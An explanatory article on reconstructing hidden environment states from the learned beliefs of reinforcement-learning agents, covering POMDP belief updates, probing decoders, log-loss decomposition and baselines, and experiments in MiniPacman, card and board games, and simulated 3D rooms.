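# Reconstructing the hidden state from an agent's beliefs to check what its world model has captured

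## Hidden states, beliefs and world models

In a partially observable environment, an agent (a program or robot that chooses actions) receives only part of the information about its surroundings. The hidden state is the full condition of the environment at a given moment. For example, an agent in a maze may see the nearest corridor but not the ghost behind the next wall, even though the ghost's position is part of the hidden state and affects what happens next. To act well, the agent has to keep an internal record of what it has observed and done, and use that record to estimate what it cannot see. Researchers call this estimate a belief.

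In a neural network, the belief is a long vector of unlabeled numbers. Researchers can turn this vector into a map, a picture or a list of object positions and compare the result with the true state. Such experiments raise two questions. The first is which objects, and which regularities in their movement, the agent's model has captured and which it has left out. The second is what a picture drawn from the belief proves about the agent.

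### The partially observable decision process

The usual mathematical description of the situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Karl Johan Åström set out the general framework in 1965, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) connected operations researchers' work on it with artificial intelligence.

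A POMDP has a set of states s, a set of actions a and a set of observations o. The transition probability T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The observation probability Z(o | s′, a) is the chance that the agent then receives observation o. The agent also earns a numerical reward that depends on the state and the action, and it tries to collect as much reward as possible. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the environment reached that state.

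The agent has to infer the hidden state s from its history, which is everything it has observed and done so far. Bayes' rule uses this history to give a probability b(s) for every possible state, and this distribution is the exact belief. A single best guess would leave out the agent's uncertainty, which can affect what it should do next. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot that is almost certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. If the robot kept only the likelier floor, it would have no reason to check by reading a sign.

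When the agent takes action a and receives observation o, the old belief b becomes a new belief b′:

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts the next state from the old belief. For each state s′, it adds up the probabilities of reaching s′ from every possible earlier state, each weighted by how probable that earlier state was. The factor Z then raises the probability of states that fit the new observation and lowers that of states that do not. The sign ∝ means that the results must still be divided by their total so that the probabilities add up to one.

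A corridor has four cells in a row, with a ghost in one of them. The agent can see into cells 1 and 2 but not cells 3 and 4.

| Event | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: the ghost may be anywhere | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The agent sees that cells 1 and 2 are empty | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The ghost moves to a random neighbouring cell | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| The agent sees that cells 1 and 2 are still empty | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

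Only the movement step needs explanation. A ghost in cell 3 moves to cell 2 or cell 4 with equal chance, so the probability of 1/2 on cell 3 splits into 1/4 on each. A ghost in cell 4 has only one neighbour, so the full 1/2 on cell 4 moves to cell 3. In the last row, the agent has learned something about two cells it cannot see from an observation in which nothing appeared.

Once the agent has computed the belief properly, it can discard the history because, as Kaelbling and colleagues put it, further data about past actions or observations would add no information about the current state. Statisticians call such a summary of the history a sufficient statistic.

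### How a network comes to hold a belief

The exact update requires T and Z, which a learning agent does not have, and a list of states small enough to compute over. Four ghosts in a maze of 100 cells have 100 million joint positions. Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, note that exact beliefs are computationally intractable in all but the simplest problems. Roboticists often approximate them with a particle filter, a collection of weighted guesses about the state. Most work in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward by trial and error, instead uses a neural network to summarize the agent's history.

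The classic choice is a recurrent network, which keeps a vector h and replaces it at every step with a function of the old vector, the last action and the new observation: hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, point out that the exact belief obeys an update of just this form, bₜ = f(bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). (Papers on machine learning usually call h the network's "hidden state", which invites confusion with the hidden state of the environment. "Learned belief" is a safer name.)

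Because h has the same form as a belief, it can serve as one, and training can supply the content. Suppose the network is trained to predict the next observation. Anything it uses from the past has to pass through h. If h doesn't keep track of the ghost after the ghost leaves cell 2, the network will predict its return badly, and training will adjust the weights to reduce that error. Over many episodes, h comes to carry what the past implies about the future, without anyone specifying that cells 3 and 4 exist.

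A vector built to predict observations can also count as a belief about things the agent does not observe. Littman, Sutton and Singh (2002) gave the mathematical reason in *Predictive Representations of State*. They replaced the belief with a list of probabilities for "tests", where a test is a sequence of actions together with the observations that might follow. They proved that any environment that a finite POMDP can describe has such a list, with no more entries than the POMDP has states, from which the probability of every other test can be calculated.

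In the ghost corridor, for example, if the belief is (b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄), the chance that the ghost will be in cell 1 after its next move is b₂/2, and the chance that it will be in cell 2 is b₁ + b₃/2. The chance that it will be in cell 2 after two moves is 3b₂/4 + b₄/2. For the belief (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2), these forecasts are 0, 1/4 and 1/4.

Conversely, three forecasts about the visible cells determine the probabilities for the invisible ones. A forecast of 0 for cell 1 means that b₂ = 0. The two-move forecast of 1/4 then requires b₄ = 1/2, so b₁ and b₃ must sum to 1/2. The one-move forecast of 1/4 for cell 2 requires b₃ = 1/2 and b₁ = 0.

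According to *World Discovery Models* (2019), a vector that can predict any future observation under any sequence of actions contains all the information in the belief. Strictly, this is true only of information that can still affect some observation. For example, if an agent sees the colour of a ball before the ball drops down a shaft from which nothing returns, the exact belief includes it, but a vector can predict every future observation without encoding the colour.

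Lambrechts and colleagues tested how closely recurrent networks track the exact belief, using a T-shaped maze. The first observation shows whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end, and the agent has to remember it along a corridor of length 50. They trained the networks to estimate future reward, without rewarding them for matching the belief. They then estimated the mutual information between the networks' memory and the exact belief, which is the number of bits that one provides about the other. Under the best policy, the exact belief in this maze amounts to about 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5, and no network below 5 bits obtained the maximum reward.

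The type of network also matters. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) distinguishes accumulating evidence (the ghost is not in cells 1 and 2) from carrying a belief through changing conditions (the ghost has moved since). The LSTM, an older recurrent design, succeeded only at accumulating evidence. Small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, succeeded at both and matched the exact probabilities to within about a thousandth of a bit. The LSTM also did worse than other recurrent designs in the T-shaped mazes.

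A transformer, however, is under less pressure to form a compact belief, because it can look back at any earlier input instead of relying on one running summary. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) restored that pressure by training a transformer to predict its own next internal vector along with the next token (a word or piece of a word). They proved that if the network makes both predictions perfectly, the internal vector must be a belief in the sense of a sufficient summary of the past.

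### World models and rollouts

The term "world model" has no agreed definition. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, accepts any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reserve the term for an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities. A definition between these two is the most useful for work on reconstruction. In this sense, a world model is a learned model that predicts how the environment, or the agent's observations, will change given the agent's actions.

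The actions are essential because the same belief can lead to very different beliefs depending on what the agent does. Kaelbling and colleagues also use a four-cell corridor, but in theirs the agent does not know its own position. The agent can recognise cell 3, the goal, but the other cells look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into the end of the corridor stays where it is. Suppose the agent starts with equal probability in cells 1, 2 and 4, moves east and does not find the goal. Its belief is then (0.10, 0.45, 0, 0.45). If it had moved west and not found the goal, its belief would be (0.90, 0.05, 0, 0.05).

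A world model can also run without new observations. It predicts the next belief from the learned belief and an action, then feeds that prediction back in with another action to predict the belief after that. This chain of predictions is called a rollout. An agent can use rollouts to compare courses of action before choosing one.

A rollout applies the sum over T from the exact update but leaves out the factor Z. If the ghost makes one more move while the agent is not looking, the belief (0, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4) becomes (1/8, 1/4, 3/8, 1/4). The belief spreads because no observation narrows it. When the model is learned, a small mistake about how ghosts move also enters the calculation again at every step, because each prediction starts from the previous one. A rollout can therefore go wrong even when its starting belief was right.

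### Decoders and ground truth

A decoder is a function that turns a learned belief into a reconstruction, which is a statement or picture of the hidden state. Some decoders are large networks that produce whole images, and others are simple formulas. Researchers call a simple decoder, such as a linear one, a probe. Calculating the ghost's four probabilities from three forecasts was linear decoding, since it took only multiplication and addition.

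*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports a similar experiment on a transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs this process can produce form a fractal inside it. A linear projection of the transformer's internal activity closely reproduced the fractal.

A researcher who runs the environment can check a reconstruction against the true hidden state. The simulator stores the ghost's cell as a variable, uses it to compute what the agent can see, and gives the agent only that observation. The researcher can log the stored cell alongside the agent's learned beliefs, fit a decoder that predicts the cell from the beliefs on some episodes, and test it on others. The test compares this decoder with one that has no access to the beliefs and predicts only from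 what is typical of the environment.

A mismatch with the ground truth does not always mean that the agent has missed something. With the belief (0, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4), a decoder that must name one cell will be wrong half the time even if the belief is correct. If the environment is small enough to compute the exact belief, that belief is a fairer standard than the true state. In larger environments, a reconstruction can still show what information has been lost. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team of the Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) recommends using reconstruction quality to trace what a compressed representation has failed to preserve, although it does not regard precise pixel-level reconstruction as the final goal of a world model.

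### Why task success is not enough

Inferring the model from how well the agent performs would be simpler than using a decoder, and theory supports this up to a point. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent able to achieve a wide range of multi-step goals in a fully observed environment must have learned a model of it, and they gave a procedure for extracting the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. If the agent is optimal on goals with up to n successive sub-goals, the procedure estimates a transition probability P with an error of at most √(2P(1−P)/(n−1)).

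With n = 51, the error is at most 0.1 for a transition that happens half the time. For a transition of probability 0.01, the limit is about 0.02, twice the probability, so a model in which that transition never happens would still satisfy the guarantee. If an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its choices place no useful limit on the transition probabilities.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to partially observed environments and to agents that randomise. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, asked what good performance implies about an agent's memory. The ghost corridor can illustrate the argument. Suppose the agent sees that cells 1 and 2 are empty. It would see the same thing whether the ghost left cell 2 on its last move and is now in cell 3, or left one move earlier, has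 not come back, and is now in cell 4.

The agent now bets on whether the ghost will be in cell 3 after its next move. If the ghost is in cell 3, it must leave, so the right bet is no. If it is in cell 4, it can only move to cell 3, so the right bet is yes. An agent whose memory merges the two histories will lose in one of these cases, and Nayebi's theorem derives from that loss a minimum average shortfall from the best achievable performance. But the theorem applies only if the agent's tasks include such bets. An agent whose tasks never depend on where the ghost is can merge the histories without performing any worse.

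An agent's choices also reveal only part of what it believes. Nayebi constructed two environments in which the probabilities differ after a certain history, but the best bet at even odds is the same for every test. Poor performance is also ambiguous, because an agent can have good information in a form it cannot use. Gupta and colleagues compared ways of encoding a belief for agents on eight tasks and found that an agent may choose its actions badly even when the encoding preserves the belief faithfully.

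Lambrechts and colleagues added randomly drifting variables to the T-shaped maze that had no bearing on the treasure. During training, the networks gained information about the relevant part of the belief and lost information about the irrelevant variables. Both trends continued long after the agents had reached the best possible policy, so the learned belief was still changing when the score could no longer improve.

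## A Pac-Man agent's memory decoded into the whole maze

MiniPacman is a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze, eats food and avoids ghosts. In 2018 Moreno, Humplik and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to play it while seeing only the 5 by 5 cells around them, then decoded the agents' learned beliefs into pictures of the whole 15 by 19 maze (*Neural belief states for partially observed domains*). An agent sees only 25 of the 285 cells at a time, so more than nine tenths of any picture has to come from memory, inference or what is the same in every game.

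### What there is to remember

*Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced the game and describes its rules. The walls never move. Each level begins with food on every square, and the game places the player, two power pills and the ghosts at random. Food disappears when the player eats it, so the missing food shows where the player has been. An agent that remembers where it has been therefore also knows where food remains.

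Ghosts are harder because they keep moving while out of sight. A ghost moves one square per step and follows the corridor until it reaches an intersection. There it cannot turn back and takes the exit that points most directly towards the player. For 19 steps after the player eats a power pill, ghosts instead take the exit that points most directly away from the player.

Nothing in these rules is random once the level has begun. An agent that has seen a ghost's position and direction, and remembers its own moves, could in principle calculate where that ghost is at every later step, so the exact belief about the ghost would stay on a single cell. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) used a later version of the game in which each ghost moves with probability 0.95 at each step. After ten steps out of sight, the chance that a ghost has never paused is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the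 exact belief covers several cells. A blurred ghost in a reconstruction would therefore indicate a fault under the first rules but could be correct under the second.

### Three ways of training the same agent

Moreno and colleagues gave all their MiniPacman agents the same architecture, in which a recurrent network maintains the learned belief and a second network uses it to choose the next move. The agents differed only in what they learned from.

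One agent learned from the game's reward alone. Another also had to reconstruct the sequence of its own observations, an unsupervised task that uses nothing beyond what the agent sees. For the last agent, the researchers attached a decoder to the belief during training and required it to reproduce the complete true maze. The decoder's errors changed the weights of the belief network as well as its own. This is supervision with privileged information, meaning information that the agent has in training and lacks when it plays. (A further agent, which always saw the whole maze, showed how much reward was available without the restriction.)

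### From a belief to a picture

To find out what each trained agent's belief contained, Moreno and colleagues trained a new decoder to reconstruct the true maze from the belief, and scored it on recordings of play held out from training. They froze the agent's weights while the decoder learned, because otherwise the decoder's errors would alter the agent and add to its belief the information the test is meant to detect.

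The decoder was DRAW, a generative network that builds an image in several steps and uses new random numbers each time, so the same belief can produce many different mazes, called samples. A good decoder will draw the same thing in a cell in every sample if the belief determines what the cell contains, but its samples will vary between two possibilities if the belief leaves both open.

It is important to generate the whole maze together because the contents of one cell can depend on the contents of another. Suppose the ghost must be in one of two cells, with equal probability. A decoder that sampled each cell independently would draw exactly one ghost only half the time. A quarter of its samples would have no ghost, and another quarter would have two.

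Moreno and colleagues also mapped the uncertainty cell by cell. The entropy of cell i is

Hᵢ = −Σᵥ p(sᵢ = v | b) log₂ p(sᵢ = v | b),

where b is the learned belief and v runs over the things that the cell might contain. A researcher can estimate these probabilities by counting samples. If a cell holds a ghost in 50 samples out of 100 and is empty in the rest, its entropy is 1 bit. If it looks the same in all 100, its entropy is 0.

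An entropy map shows how much the samples vary, not whether they are right, so entropy is also low when the samples agree on the wrong place for a ghost. Adding up the entropies of separate cells can also overstate the uncertainty about the whole maze. If a ghost is equally likely to be in either of two cells, each cell has an entropy of 1 bit, but the total uncertainty is only 1 bit because knowing whether the ghost is in one cell tells you whether it is in the other.

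### Ghosts and eaten food

The decoder predicted the maze best from the beliefs of the agent trained with the true state, followed by the agent trained to reconstruct its observations and then the agent trained on reward alone. Moreno and colleagues published pictures for the first and last of these. The agent trained with the true state kept track of the ghosts and remembered which food it had eaten. The reward-only agent's entropy map showed much less ghost tracking and memory of eaten food, and its samples agreed less well with the real maze. For the agent trained to reconstruct its observations, they published only the score, which does not separate ghosts from food.

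The reward-only agent remembers eaten food poorly, even though this information matters to its task, since it earns reward by finding what is left. This differs from the memory loss that Lambrechts and colleagues found in recurrent agents, which involved variables irrelevant to the task. Moreno and colleagues suggest that reward alone may be too weak a signal to form a good belief. Reconstructing observations corrects the network more often, for example whenever it predicts food in a corridor that the agent has already cleared. Even so, they judged that the unsupervised methods of the time might be too weak to produce a strong memory.

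### When the true state is part of the training

The best of the three results is the weakest evidence of what an agent discovers by itself. Training had already pushed that agent towards a belief from which a decoder could reproduce the maze, and the test then measured how well a decoder could do so. The researchers had decided beforehand that the world consists of cells, that cells contain ghosts or food, and that the agent should keep track of them all. If the training target had listed only food, that target would not have pushed the network to track ghosts.

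The result is still a useful reference because it shows that a succession of small windows contains enough information to track ghosts and eaten food, and that a network of this design can store it. When a decoder finds less in the other two agents, insufficient memory is therefore probably not the reason. Moreno and colleagues describe supervision with the true state as an "upper bound" for unsupervised modelling, which is best read as a practical target rather than a proven limit. Only the agents that never received the true state can provide evidence that beliefs can come to include ghosts and food without explicit labels.

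Moreno and colleagues found that supervision also increased the agents' reward significantly, and that unsupervised prediction increased it modestly, in both MiniPacman and a second environment called Numpad. In Numpad, a robot ball has to roll over numbered tiles in a certain order, but it sees only part of that order. A correct tile lights up, and a wrong one turns all the tiles off. The hidden part of the order doesn't change the way a ghost's position does, and the agent can learn it by trying tiles and remembering its failures.

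*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) reports a less favourable result from a small experiment. The agent had to guess a hidden label from noisy observations, and could wait for more of them at a small penalty. Adding the true posterior mean and variance as training targets left the return about the same under familiar noise (0.921 against 0.919) and lowered it from 0.650 to 0.634 when the noise was stronger than in training. This is only slight evidence of harm, since there were three runs and the reported spread around the 0.650 figure was 0.015. Still, it suggests that a belief taught from the true state can fit the training conditions too closely.

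### What a decoder's score consists of

A decoder can do badly because the hidden state was unknowable, because the learned belief lost information, or because the decoder failed to extract information that the belief contained. We can write these causes as separate quantities using the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder gave the true state. With logarithms to base 2, a decoder that gave the true state a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, and one that gave it 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits.

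In the notation of Moreno and colleagues, h is the agent's history and b is its learned belief (the vector that the previous section wrote as h). Let q(s | b) be the decoder's probability for state s, and let p(s | b) be the actual frequency of s among all the moments at which the agent holds belief b. For any single state,

−log q(s | b) = −log p(s | b) + log [p(s | b) / q(s | b)].

Averaged over states and beliefs, the first term on the right becomes H(s | b), the uncertainty about the state that remains once b is known. The second becomes the expected Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between p and q, which is never negative and is the extra loss from using the decoder's probabilities instead of the correct ones. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) derives this decomposition for decoders of language models.

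The remaining step uses the fact that the agent computes b from h. Anyone who has the whole history learns nothing more about the state from being given b as well, so H(s | h, b) = H(s | h). By definition, the mutual information I(s; h | b) is H(s | b) − H(s | h, b). It follows that H(s | b) = H(s | h) + I(s; h | b), and the full identity is

expected log loss = H(s | h) + I(s; h | b) + E[KL(p(s | b) ‖ q(s | b))].

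H(s | h) is the uncertainty about the state that remains even with the exact belief, so no agent could remove it. I(s; h | b) is the information about the state that the history contains but the learned belief lacks. The KL term is the information in the learned belief that the decoder failed to extract.

In the four-cell corridor, the agent has just seen that cells 1 and 2 are empty, so the exact belief about the ghost's position assigns probability 1/2 to each of cells 3 and 4.

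| Case | Decoder's probabilities for cells 1 to 4 | Unknowable | Lost by the belief | Not read by the decoder | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact belief, perfect decoder | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Belief that lost the observation, perfect decoder | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 2 bits |
| Exact belief, imperfect decoder | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 1 bit | 0 | 0.32 bits | 1.32 bits |

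In the last case, the true cell gets a probability of 0.4 wherever the ghost is, and −log₂ 0.4 is 1.32. These figures are for one history. Over all starting positions, the ghost is visible half the time, so the unknowable part of the loss averages 0.5 bits. An agent that never retained its observation would still have an average loss of 2 bits, 1.5 of them due to information missing from its belief.

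In Numpad, the decoder's design can add to the last term because the network gave a separate probability distribution for each of the four places in the sequence. If an agent has narrowed the order down to 1-2-4-3 or 1-3-4-2, and both are equally likely, one bit of uncertainty remains. But separate distributions can only split the probability between 2 and 3 for the second tile, and again for the fourth, so each of the two possible orders gets a probability of 1/4. The log loss is then 2 bits, and the extra bit comes entirely from the form of the output.

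For MiniPacman, the loss that Moreno and colleagues plotted is at least as large as the true log loss, because DRAW gives only a lower bound on an image's log probability. Part of the difference between two agents could therefore come from how loose the bound is for each, although this seems unlikely to explain differences that are also visible in the pictures.

### Lost by the belief or missed by the decoder

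The log loss alone does not show how much information the belief lost and how much the decoder missed. A total of 1.32 bits could come from an imperfect decoder, as in the table, or from a perfect decoder reading a slightly blurred belief. Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best-performing decoder available, however complex. Since the KL term cannot be negative, every decoder's loss is an upper bound on H(s | b), and the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. If several powerful decoders all fail to find the ghost, it is more likely that the belief has lost the ghost's position.

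But information that a powerful decoder can extract may be useless to the agent. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out that a code assigning every sentence a unique number contains as much information as a language model's representation, but is much less useful. So they measure usable information, defined relative to a chosen family of decoders, such as linear ones. By this measure, the claim that the belief contains the ghost's position is incomplete until the researcher says which decoders can recover it.

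### What a decoder scores without the belief

A decoder can predict much of a maze without using the agent's beliefs, because the walls are the same in every game and food is everywhere at the start of a level. With enough training, it will draw both correctly even if its input is blank. Measuring simple accuracy makes this problem worse, because in a maze of 285 cells with one ghost, a decoder that never draws a ghost is right about ghosts in 99.6 percent of cells.

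The belief-blind baseline is the score of a decoder that works under these conditions. Its lowest possible log loss is H(s), the uncertainty about the state before any observation, which is 2 bits for the ghost in the corridor. How much a decoder with access to the belief improves on this baseline measures what the belief contributed. Walls don't affect the comparison, because neither decoder incurs any loss on them. For food, a fair baseline decoder should also be given the time elapsed in the level, since more food will be missing later on, whatever route the agent took.

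Work on language models shows how much a baseline can change a conclusion. Pimentel and colleagues tested whether BERT, a language model that represents each word in context, contained more information about parts of speech than the isolated word. They estimated that it did in only five of eleven languages. In the other six, a decoder could have scored well on BERT's representations while showing little about what the model did with context.

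In MiniPacman the current window raises a similar difficulty, because the agent needs no memory to locate a ghost in view. Hewitt and colleagues' remedy is conditional probing, which trains one decoder on the baseline information alone and another on the baseline plus the representation, then takes the difference in their performance. If the baseline is the current window, that difference measures what the agent's memory adds to it. The belief is also not penalized for not storing a copy of the window.

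An untrained recurrent network is arguably worth adding as a baseline. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, fixed the recurrent part of their agents at its random starting values and trained only the layers around it. The frozen networks supported recall over hundreds of steps, and the agents did about as well as fully trained ones on most tasks. A random network can retain earlier inputs because each new vector mixes the latest input with the previous vector. The traces of earlier inputs fade gradually, and a decoder can be trained to recover them.

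A decoder might then recover some of the eaten food from an agent whose memory had learned nothing about food. A powerful enough decoder might even recover the ghosts by working out their later movements from the remembered sightings. Only an improvement over the untrained network shows that training made the hidden state easier to recover.

### Average pictures and sampled pictures

Even a decoder that reads the belief perfectly can produce a misleading picture. Networks that output images are usually trained to minimise the squared difference between their output and the true image. The output with the smallest expected error is the average of the images that are still possible, weighted by their probabilities. If the ghost is equally likely to be in cells 3 and 4, that average is (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), which looks like two faint ghosts, although the corridor has only one ghost and it is never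 faint. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) explains that the average of valid photographs can likewise be an unnatural blur instead of a valid photograph.

If the decoder outputs coordinates instead of a picture, averaging can be more misleading. A ghost known to be in either cell 2 or cell 4, with equal probability, has an average position of 3, where it cannot be. Adding the variance does not fully solve the problem because, as Gupta and colleagues note, a belief with one peak and a symmetric belief with several can have similar means and variances but call for entirely different actions.

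A sampling decoder draws one sharp ghost, in cell 3 half the time and in cell 4 half the time. Every picture shows a possible state of the corridor, but half are wrong. The sampling decoder does worse on squared error. If the ghost is in cell 3, the average picture has an error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. A sample has an error of 0 when it is right and 1² + 1² = 2 when it is wrong, which averages to 1.

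The factor of two holds in general, as *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (2024) notes. The true state and the sample are independent draws from the same distribution, so the variance counts twice in the sample's error but only once in the average picture's. A researcher who compared decoders by squared error would therefore prefer the one that outputs the average, even though it draws impossible corridors. The log loss avoids this because it scores the probabilities rather than any particular picture.

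A single sample can show a sharp ghost in cell 3 whether the belief is certain or evenly divided, so only repeated samples reveal the uncertainty. Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* when they trained one player to model another's belief. In their game, a tiger is behind one of two doors. The first player may or may not know which, and the second has to predict whether the first will open a door or wait. A single sample from the first player's belief is "left" half the time in both situations. Five samples are all "left" half the time if the first player knows where the tiger is, but about 3 percent of the time if not.

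Game-playing programs now plan using sampled hidden states. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. In *Learned Belief Search*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) trained a network to generate a player's own hand one card at a time, each card depending on those already generated, and tried out moves against the sampled hands. This gave 55 to 91 percent of the benefit of searching with exact beliefs, using about 1/36 to 1/5 of the computation. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe Ataraxos, which also plans with sampled hidden states, in the board game Stratego, where there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws.

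### The exact belief as a second standard

The belief networks in Hanabi and Stratego learn to predict the hidden state directly from the information available to the player, whereas the MiniPacman decoder uses the playing agent's memory. The belief networks' samples therefore show what someone could infer from the history, which may be more than the playing agent has retained.

The exact belief is a fairer standard than the ground truth alone. Where it is too large to compute, a network trained directly on histories is useful because its log loss gives an upper estimate of H(s | h), the entropy of the hidden state given the history. If this network predicts the ghosts much better than a decoder that reads the agent's belief, the agent has probably lost information or stored it in a form that the decoder cannot use.

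This standard is also needed when the agents play differently. An agent that survives longer eats more food and has a longer route to remember, so H(s | h) may differ among the three MiniPacman agents. One solution is to feed the same recorded observations and actions through each frozen network, but a network may do worse on histories unlike those it produces itself. When Lambrechts and colleagues tested their agents on histories generated with some random actions, the learned beliefs still contained information about the exact belief, but less as the share of random actions rose.

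Calibration is a partial substitute when neither the exact belief nor a good estimate of it is available. Of all the cells where a decoder gives a ghost a probability of 0.5, about half should contain one. This test exposes overconfidence, but a decoder can pass it without using any information about the particular game. For example, a decoder that always gives each cell in the corridor a probability of 1/4 is perfectly calibrated at the start of an episode.

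No legitimate decoder can beat the exact belief on average. In the identity, the other two terms are zero at best, so the lowest possible log loss is H(s | h). Nor can any decoder do better on average at naming a single state than one that picks the most likely state under the exact belief. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) uses the decoder based on the exact belief as its reference because it has the smallest possible error. If a decoder chooses correctly between cells 3 and 4 ten times out of ten, luck is an unlikely explanation, since the chance is 1 in 1,024.

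A reconstruction that reliably does better than the exact belief is a sign that information about the hidden state has leaked to the decoder from somewhere other than the agent's history. The decoder may have memorised where the ghosts were because the test episodes also appeared in its training data. A recording error may have paired each maze with the belief from one step later, after the ghost had come into view. The researcher should also check the exact belief, because a mistake in the assumed movement rules would make it too easy to beat.

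## Objects an agent remembers and objects it ignores in 3D rooms

Ghosts and food affect the score in MiniPacman, so an agent that plays for reward benefits from remembering them. In *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018) removed the reward. Their agents moved at random through simulated 3D rooms, seeing only the view ahead, while a network learned to predict what they would see. The researchers then used a decoder to test whether they could recover the agent's position, its past positions and the objects' positions from the learned belief. The agent's position was usually easy to recover, but the objects' positions were hard to recover except in a room where touching an object had drastic consequences.

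### Three ways to train on prediction

All the networks built their beliefs the same way. One part compressed each camera image into 512 numbers, and a recurrent part combined these with the last action and the previous belief to produce a new belief, also of 512 numbers. The networks differed in what they were trained to predict.

In next-frame prediction, the network predicts the next camera image from the belief and the agent's next action. Training compares the predicted image with the real one pixel by pixel, so every visible detail affects the training error. But the network outputs a single image, so when several next views are possible, it can only average them.

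Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) replaces drawing with recognition. The network receives the belief and an observation, which is either what the agent really saw some steps later or one picked at random from the training data. It has to output the probability that the observation is the real one. If the two kinds are equally common, the best output for an observation o is

p(o | b) / [p(o | b) + p(o)],

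where p(o | b) is the probability of seeing o at that later step given the belief b, and p(o) is how common o is overall. If the belief makes the sight of a red door four times as likely as usual, the right output is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. A belief that supports the right output for every observation must contain a whole distribution over future views, which an average image can't express. In practice, though, the network can ignore any detail that it does not need for telling real observations from random ones.

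The last method, which Guo and colleagues call CPC|Action, also gives the network the actions the agent takes between now and the later observation. Without these actions, a forecast has to cover what the agent would see after turning left and after turning right.

How well the contrastive methods worked depended on how far ahead the network had to predict. In a maze, the decoder's loss for the agent's position was 0.638 when CPC|Action predicted one step ahead and 0.182 when it predicted up to 30 steps ahead. The next view usually resembles the present one, so a network probably needs little memory to pick it out from random views.

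### Low losses from memorised positions

The decoder was a small network trained to predict the true state, and its errors did not alter the belief. Guo and colleagues used it in four environments, and it recovered the agent's position and orientation most easily where the scenery was simple. In a plain room with fixed objects, next-frame prediction did best (a loss of 0.118, against 0.240 for CPC|Action), but CPC|Action did better in a hilly outdoor landscape (1.589 against 1.831). The contrastive methods were slightly better at recording the agent's past path. The path also affects which objects remain, because the agent removes objects by collecting them.

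The losses for object positions are below. They are comparable only within a row, since the environments differ in size and object placement.

| Environment | Object positions | Next frame | CPC, 30 steps | CPC\|Action, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-object room | The same in every episode | 0.043 | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| Nearly symmetrical room | New in every episode | 0.484 | 0.481 | 0.484 |
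| Maze | New in every episode | 0.322 | 0.325 | 0.323 |
| Outdoor terrain | Set by the map, from a limited stock of maps | 0.181 | 0.131 | 0.139 |

The fixed-object room has the lowest losses, but they are the weakest evidence of what the belief contains. The objects start every episode in the same places, so a decoder can memorise those places without using the belief, as it can with the walls in MiniPacman. Guo and colleagues think the decoder did this. Results from the one-step version of CPC|Action support their explanation. Decoding the agent's position from its belief gave a much worse loss, 0.689, yet its object loss was still only 0.049. Guo and colleagues did not report a belief-blind baseline, which would have shown whether the decoder needed the belief to locate the objects.

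A decoder cannot memorise object positions that change every episode. In the symmetrical room and the maze, the losses for object position hardly varied between methods. In the room, they ranged from 0.481 to 0.498, including the one-step versions, while the losses for the agent's own position differed by a factor of more than four. Guo and colleagues concluded that these beliefs contained no information about where the objects were.

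The terrain falls between these cases. The belief contributes some information about the objects there, since the object loss rose to about 0.31 when the contrastive networks predicted only one step ahead. But each map has its own object positions, so the belief only needs to identify the map, and the decoder can fill in the positions it learned in training. If someone moved an object on a familiar map, this kind of decoder would probably still draw it in the old place.

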